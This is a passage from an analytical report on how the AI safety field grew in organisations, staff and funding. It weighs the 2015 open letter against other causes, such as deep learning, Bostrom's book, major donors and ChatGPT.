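| *Activism by the AI Community* | AI researchers, engineers and campaigners, mainly in the US and Europe | Letters, principles, boycotts and protests |
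| Gebru and Torres | The movement to build general AI | The history of seven ideologies |
| Westerstrand and colleagues | Mainly company leaders and British politicians | Selected public statements |
| Bareis and colleagues | Academics writing about existential risk | 81 papers from two databases |
| Silva and Oduro | Researchers at ten conferences | Titles and abstracts |

A finding about one group may not be true of another. Bareis and colleagues found discussion of machine consciousness in journals, but the subject hardly features in the conference papers, most of which are about interpreting models, attacking them or training them to behave. A critic who combines the two can end up criticizing engineers with a messianic faith in conscious machines, who do not exist.

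Bareis and colleagues read speculative papers about the future, while Silva and Oduro counted technical papers about existing models. Both studies found that the writers paid little attention to the people and institutions around the technology, and their agreement is more convincing because they examined different material. Belfield also agrees with Ahmed and colleagues that shared culture gives the community influence, although he admired what it had achieved and they wanted others to examine its claims more critically.

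Only Belfield looked closely at what letters achieved, and he also gives them the most credit. The other researchers were answering different questions, so the fact that they didn't discuss the effects of letters is not evidence that letters had none.

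## Growth figures and rival explanations

The AI safety field's organisations, staff and funding all grew enormously after the open letter of January 2015. The field spent less than $2 million in 2014, and its main funders gave more than $500 million in 2025. If the letter made the field grow, all three should have risen faster after it than before, but the figures from before the letter are poor. Several other events of those years could also explain the growth.

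### Three kinds of count

The longest series of figures comes from the tax filings of the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. *SIAI* (2011), a review by a prospective donor, covers 2002 to 2009 and has no data for the institute's first two years. It shows that the institute relied on a small number of donors. In 2007, Peter Thiel and two others together gave $323,000. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists income and spending for every year from 2010 to 2024.

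Staff figures start in 2014, when the *Financial Times* cited Luke Muehlhauser as saying that only five people were working on how to keep superhuman AI friendly. In a clarification published by MIRI, he explained that he had added up fractions of people's time and counted only explicit technical research.

Eight years later, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents, 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. Stephen McAleese repeated the count in September 2025 and got about 1,100, of whom 600 were in technical work. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others, which he found partly with an AI search tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published research. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that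 this counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety groups, and so missed many academics and several Chinese institutes. The researcher also said the centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. McAleese had also listed one organisation twice.

The newest figures measure funding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders individually. Its 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, though this total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. For the years around the letter, the best source is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which estimated what organisations spent on reducing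 existential risk from superintelligence.

| Year | Technical organisations so far | Full-time staff | MIRI's spending | Wider funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 | No count | $0.6 million | No estimate |
| 2014 | 5 | About 5, on a strict definition | $0.9 million | $1.75 million spent |
| 2015 | 5 | 30 to 50, estimated later | $1.7 million | $3.3 million spent |
| 2016 | 10 | No count | $1.8 million | $6.6 million spent |
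| 2017 | 11 | No count | $2.1 million | $10.5 million forecast |
| 2022 | 39 | About 400 | $5.3 million | No estimate |
| 2024 | 64 | No count | $6.5 million | $168 million committed by one funder |
| 2025 | 69 | About 1,100 | No figure | $566 million given |

The second column counts the founding dates in McAleese's 2025 list, excluding the duplicate. The list includes a few organisations that have since closed, but it probably misses others that closed long before he compiled it, which would make early growth look slower than it was.

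### The rate before and after 2015

The average yearly growth rate over *n* years is

(final figure ÷ first figure)^(1/*n*) − 1.

MIRI's spending rose from $644,669 in 2010 to $947,787 in 2014, an increase of 47 per cent, or about 10 per cent a year. Only MIRI's spending and the list of organisations go back far enough for a comparison.

| Measure | 2010–14 | 2014–19 | 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
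| MIRI's spending | 10% a year | 45% a year | 1% a year |
| Technical organisations | 14% a year | 21% a year | 38% a year |

MIRI's spending grew faster after the letter than before it, but the earlier rate is low largely because the institute stopped running the Singularity Summit after 2012. Its spending fell by almost half the next year, from $1.3 million to $0.7 million. Spending had grown by 43 per cent a year from 2010 to 2012, and it grew by 35 per cent from 2013 to 2014, still before the letter. It jumped by 74 per cent in 2015, but MIRI began that year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for more than two years at its 2014 rate, so it could have afforded to expand without any new donors.

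MIRI is also a poor proxy for the field in later years. Its spending levelled off after 2020 while the field's grew sharply. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million, nearly three times as much as MIRI, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

Growth in the number of organisations changed less around 2015, and the early counts are tiny. The number of technical organisations rose from three in 2010 to five in 2014, or 14 per cent a year. If McAleese had missed one in 2014, the true rate would be 19 per cent, close to the 21 per cent of the next five years. He lists no technical organisation founded in 2015 and five in 2016, but this may not reflect a delayed effect of the letter, because two of the five are the research groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, who were both still graduate students in 2016.

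Staff numbers can't show a break because nobody made a comparable count before 2014. The growth rate after the letter also depends on the starting figure. Growth from Muehlhauser's five people to the 300 technical researchers of 2022 works out at 67 per cent a year. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 researchers then, and starting from 30 would make the rate 39 per cent.

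McAleese's own figure for 2015 was about 50, and he agreed that it was too high. He had assumed that each organisation always had as many staff as it has now. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened, although AI Impacts found only three or four there at the end of 2016. In his 2022 count, McAleese had assumed instead that organisations start with one person and grow steadily. His estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 in that count to over 100 in the later one, and he suggested this was because he had included more organisations and changed this assumption. Because the later count holds staff constant, its curve mostly reflects when organisations were founded and is not separate evidence of growth.

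Funding figures have similar problems. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events since 2005, gives about $28 million for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for the same funder and year because its figure includes security and field-building. Comparing an early figure that uses the narrow definition with a later one that uses the broad definition would overstate growth about sixfold.

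### Where the letter's money shows up

AI Impacts estimated that spending across the field nearly doubled in 2015, from $1.75 million to $3.28 million. MIRI's growth accounts for about $0.7 million of this. Industry research, estimated at zero in 2014, accounts for another $0.7 million. The grants Elon Musk funded after the letter contributed nothing to the 2015 rise, because AI Impacts assumed the winners did not start spending until 2016.

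The estimate assumed that grantees spent 37 per cent of their money in 2016. On $7 million of grants that comes to $2.6 million, which would be most of that year's $3.3 million increase if the estimate included every grant in full. This is the clearest sign of the letter's effect in any of the figures, though the letter would have added nothing to the total without a wealthy donor such as Musk.

Spending can also rise without more people doing the work. AI Impacts estimated that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, and that someone who moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much as before. Several of the field's main researchers made such moves in 2016.

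### Deep learning and Bostrom's book

Deep learning took off in 2012, more than two years before the letter. If it drove the growth, new organisations should have followed its advances and newcomers should have worked on neural networks, and both happened. Of the 69 technical organisations McAleese lists, 23 date from 2021 and 2022, soon after GPT-3 had shown what large language models could do. MIRI, one of the two main research groups in 2014, put little emphasis on deep learning, but by 2025 two of the three largest categories in McAleese's list were the safety of language models and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The letter could have had a delayed effect, since a student who read it in 2015 might have finished a doctorate by 2021, but that would not explain why so many people arrived together just after a technical advance.

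The effect of *Superintelligence* is much harder to separate from that of the letter, because the book came out only six months earlier. Growth that began in the second half of 2014 would favour the book as the explanation. Yearly totals cannot show when in the year growth began, but monthly records of donations or job applications might.

Histories of the field offer a partial check. Burden et al. divide it into three eras: speculation before 2000, formal work from 2000 until Bostrom's book, and a modern period that begins "shortly after" its publication. They credit the field's growth to the book and deep learning, not to the letter. Their chapter appeared in a volume co-edited by Martin Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre that helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, so they had no obvious reason to play the letter down. But they were writing a history of ideas, and the letter contained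 few new ones. They also didn't test their dates against staff numbers or funding.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives the letter more credit, describing the conference as the source of both the letter and "the field's first big donor", Open Philanthropy. This is too much credit for the conference and the letter, because Holden Karnofsky was already hoping in June 2014 to make AI risk a priority.

The letter was partly a product of growth already under way in the field. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom called research on controlling superintelligence "tiny but burgeoning" and wrote that people were already working to bring talent and funding into it. He wrote this for publication around the time of the Puerto Rico conference, before the letter could have had any effect.

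### Rich donors and effective altruism

If a field depends on a few rich donors, its income should change suddenly with their fortunes and decisions. MIRI's income rose from $7.8 million in 2020 to $25.6 million in 2021, then fell to $1.9 million in 2022. Timelines attributes the 2021 peak largely to cryptocurrency gifts, including one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The letters do not explain a rise that reversed within a year, and MIRI's spending fell slightly in 2021 even as its income rose.

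Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants jumped in the same way, from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. A month before that grant, AI Impacts had forecast that the whole field would spend $10.5 million that year. Funding is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 total in Manifund's bulletin, so one funder's change of mind could look like a turning point for the field.

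Effective altruism grew from about 2009. If it was the main cause of the field's growth, the field should have grown fairly steadily before and after 2015, with many newcomers arriving through the movement's groups and training programmes. The counts of organisations fit this, but they don't show how people joined. The movement's effect is also hard to separate from that of the rich donors, since Open Philanthropy belonged to both groups.

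The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provides a rough test of whether the field's growth depended on FTX money. The exchange's charitable fund had promised about $160 million and had given AI safety at least $18.7 million. McAleese's list has 14 new technical organisations in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, so either the collapse did little damage or other money quickly replaced the lost funding. Government money was one replacement. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that it overtook philanthropy around 2023, with about $159 million from the British government's AI safety institute alone.

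### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If its popularity caused the later growth, the increase should start in 2023 and be greatest in policy, where public attention matters most. McAleese's list of policy and other non-technical organisations fits this explanation well, with six from 2021 and 2022 and 18 from the next two years. The explanation fits the technical side less well, because the surge there began in 2021.

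The timing of growth in research papers also favours ChatGPT as the explanation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 351 preprints on safety in 2021 and 427 in 2022, a rise of 22 per cent. The total then more than doubled in each of the next two years, to 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024, and reached 3,813 in 2025. Some of this reflects the growth of AI research in general. At major machine-learning conferences, the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, while their share of all accepted papers rose about 25-fold, so roughly a factor of four came from the conferences getting bigger.

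The increase after 2022 is the clearest break in these figures, and it came eight years after the 2015 letter. But the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came out within six months of ChatGPT, so yearly counts cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's. Nor can they separate the effect of the 2015 letter from that of *Superintelligence*.

### Counts and decisions

The counts are good enough to rule out some strong claims. The letter did not start the field's growth, and the grants that followed it cannot explain the rise in spending in 2015. The number of technical organisations did not grow fastest in the years just after the letter. But the letter could have had a large effect that no count would show, for example by persuading one person who later directed a foundation's money.

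Only a record of a donor's decision could show whether the letter influenced it. By Open Philanthropy's own account, its staff were already investigating AI risk when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference. They paused most of that work until they had attended, and read the letter afterwards. A yearly table would leave out this sequence and show only a new donor in 2015, just as the letter came out. The conference may have delayed Open Philanthropy's decision by a few months, although it also made the staff more confident.

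The same funder, Coefficient Giving, cites several reasons for its much larger increase in 2026, including rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, the fast-growing revenue of AI companies and the prospect that new donors will soon enter the field. It does not mention an open letter, although 1,171 employees of AI companies had published one that July.
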